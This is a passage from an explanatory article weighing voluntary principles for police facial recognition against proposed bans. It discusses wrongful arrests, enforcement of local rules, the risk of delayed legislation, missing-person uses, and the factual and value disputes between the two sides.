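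A stronger reply to campaigners is that a ban would not prevent human error. Detectives would still ask officers and witnesses whether they recognised the person in a picture, and those people may also find it harder to tell apart faces of another race.

But software creates a risk that witnesses usually don't, because it can search millions of strangers and find the one who looks most like the culprit. Maryland detectives would probably never have heard of Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma without a face search. Researchers would need the error rate for each method to know whether a ban would reduce wrongful arrests overall.

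### Do safeguards fail?

Some campaign groups see little value in further promises of careful use. In 2024 an assistant police chief from Miami told Congress that officers there treat matches "like an anonymous tip". But EFF reports that his department arrested Jason Vernau after a false match, despite readily available evidence that he was the wrong man. The ACLU of Maine says that immigration agents treat Mobile Fortify's results as definitive. La Quadrature du Net blames the French data protection regulator and the police inspectorate for failing to prevent the misuse of BriefCam.

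Detroit is the best evidence against the claim that safeguards never change what police do. Its police ran only nine face searches in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That was 91 percent fewer than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches that year. The drop followed tighter rules and lawsuits over wrongful arrests, but it doesn't prove that the remaining searches were sound.

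Unlike the Framework, Detroit's rules are also enforceable in court. Bans need enforcement too, since police in San Francisco and Austin got around theirs with help from other agencies.

### Do voluntary rules delay law?

Another objection is that voluntary rules make a disputed technology look respectable and reduce the pressure for legislation. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future criticised Amazon's moratorium on similar grounds.

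The objection also applies to the Framework. The names of INTERPOL and a UN institute lend it authority, and its foreword says it works, although the pilot did not test whether police complied. A force could announce that it follows the principles after an assessment no outsider has checked, and a minister could then cite the announcement as a reason not to pass a law. Someone who wants a ban could therefore oppose the Framework while agreeing that each of its principles would improve current practice.

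The publishers can answer that they want legislation and offer the principles as a guide for it. The Framework evidently didn't stop governments from legislating. Montana, Maryland and the EU all adopted binding rules after the 2021 draft, and Britain has announced plans for a law.

But those governments might have acted anyway, so their laws are weak evidence about countries less interested in regulation. A government that dropped or postponed a bill and cited the Framework as its reason would be a clearer sign of harm. Principle 2.4 would make that easier, because it accepts a police policy in place of a law.

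### Abused children and missing people

The World Economic Forum and its partners are more cautious than supporters of facial recognition, who often point to its use in finding missing children and victims of trafficking. They say that investigators usually identify abused children by other means, that databases of missing people often don't include minors, and that a child's face changes so much with age that an old photograph may be of little use.

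Software can still help by grouping pictures of the same child from different sources. Investigators can also search for an abuser's face in national and INTERPOL databases. When a country asks INTERPOL to help find a missing person, INTERPOL checks whether another country has recorded that face, perhaps as a criminal. The same system can help identify someone who has died abroad.

A legislature could ban most police facial recognition searches and exempt these uses, as Amazon does for missing persons. This would answer much of the objection that a ban would abandon victims. But police would still need the software, databases and trained staff, so they could also run forbidden searches. A separate unit with its own restricted database would reduce that risk.

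For ordinary crimes, it is harder to estimate how much a ban would hinder police. In Croydon, for example, police arrested 173 people, but the benefit of the cameras there depends on how many of those people police would have found without them, and how much later.

### Facts and values

If the software never made a mistake and a judge approved every search in advance, someone who opposes the technology mainly because of wrongful arrests could accept it. EFF still would not, because it objects to giving police the power to identify anyone in a crowd. That disagreement is about how much power a state should have, so more accurate tests can't settle it.

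The publishers say their text "is about balance", but a commitment to balance doesn't guarantee that police may use the technology. Two people who both accept balancing may disagree about whether catching a dangerous fugitive justifies scanning 10,000 faces. The United Nations report also points out that tests of necessity and proportionality can show that "certain measures must not be taken".

Other disputes are factual, such as how many people avoid protests because of the cameras, whether enforceable rules prevent wrongful arrests, and how many crimes police would solve without face searches. Better evidence on these questions could change people's minds.

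The two sides also disagree about what should happen until that evidence exists. The UN human rights office wants authorities to show that remote recognition in public is accurate and fair before they use it. The Framework requires an independent bias test before deployment but sets no pass mark, so police can start using the software and look for remaining errors as they go. The UN's approach may leave some offenders free in the meantime, while the Framework's may lead police to arrest some innocent people before anyone finds the errors.
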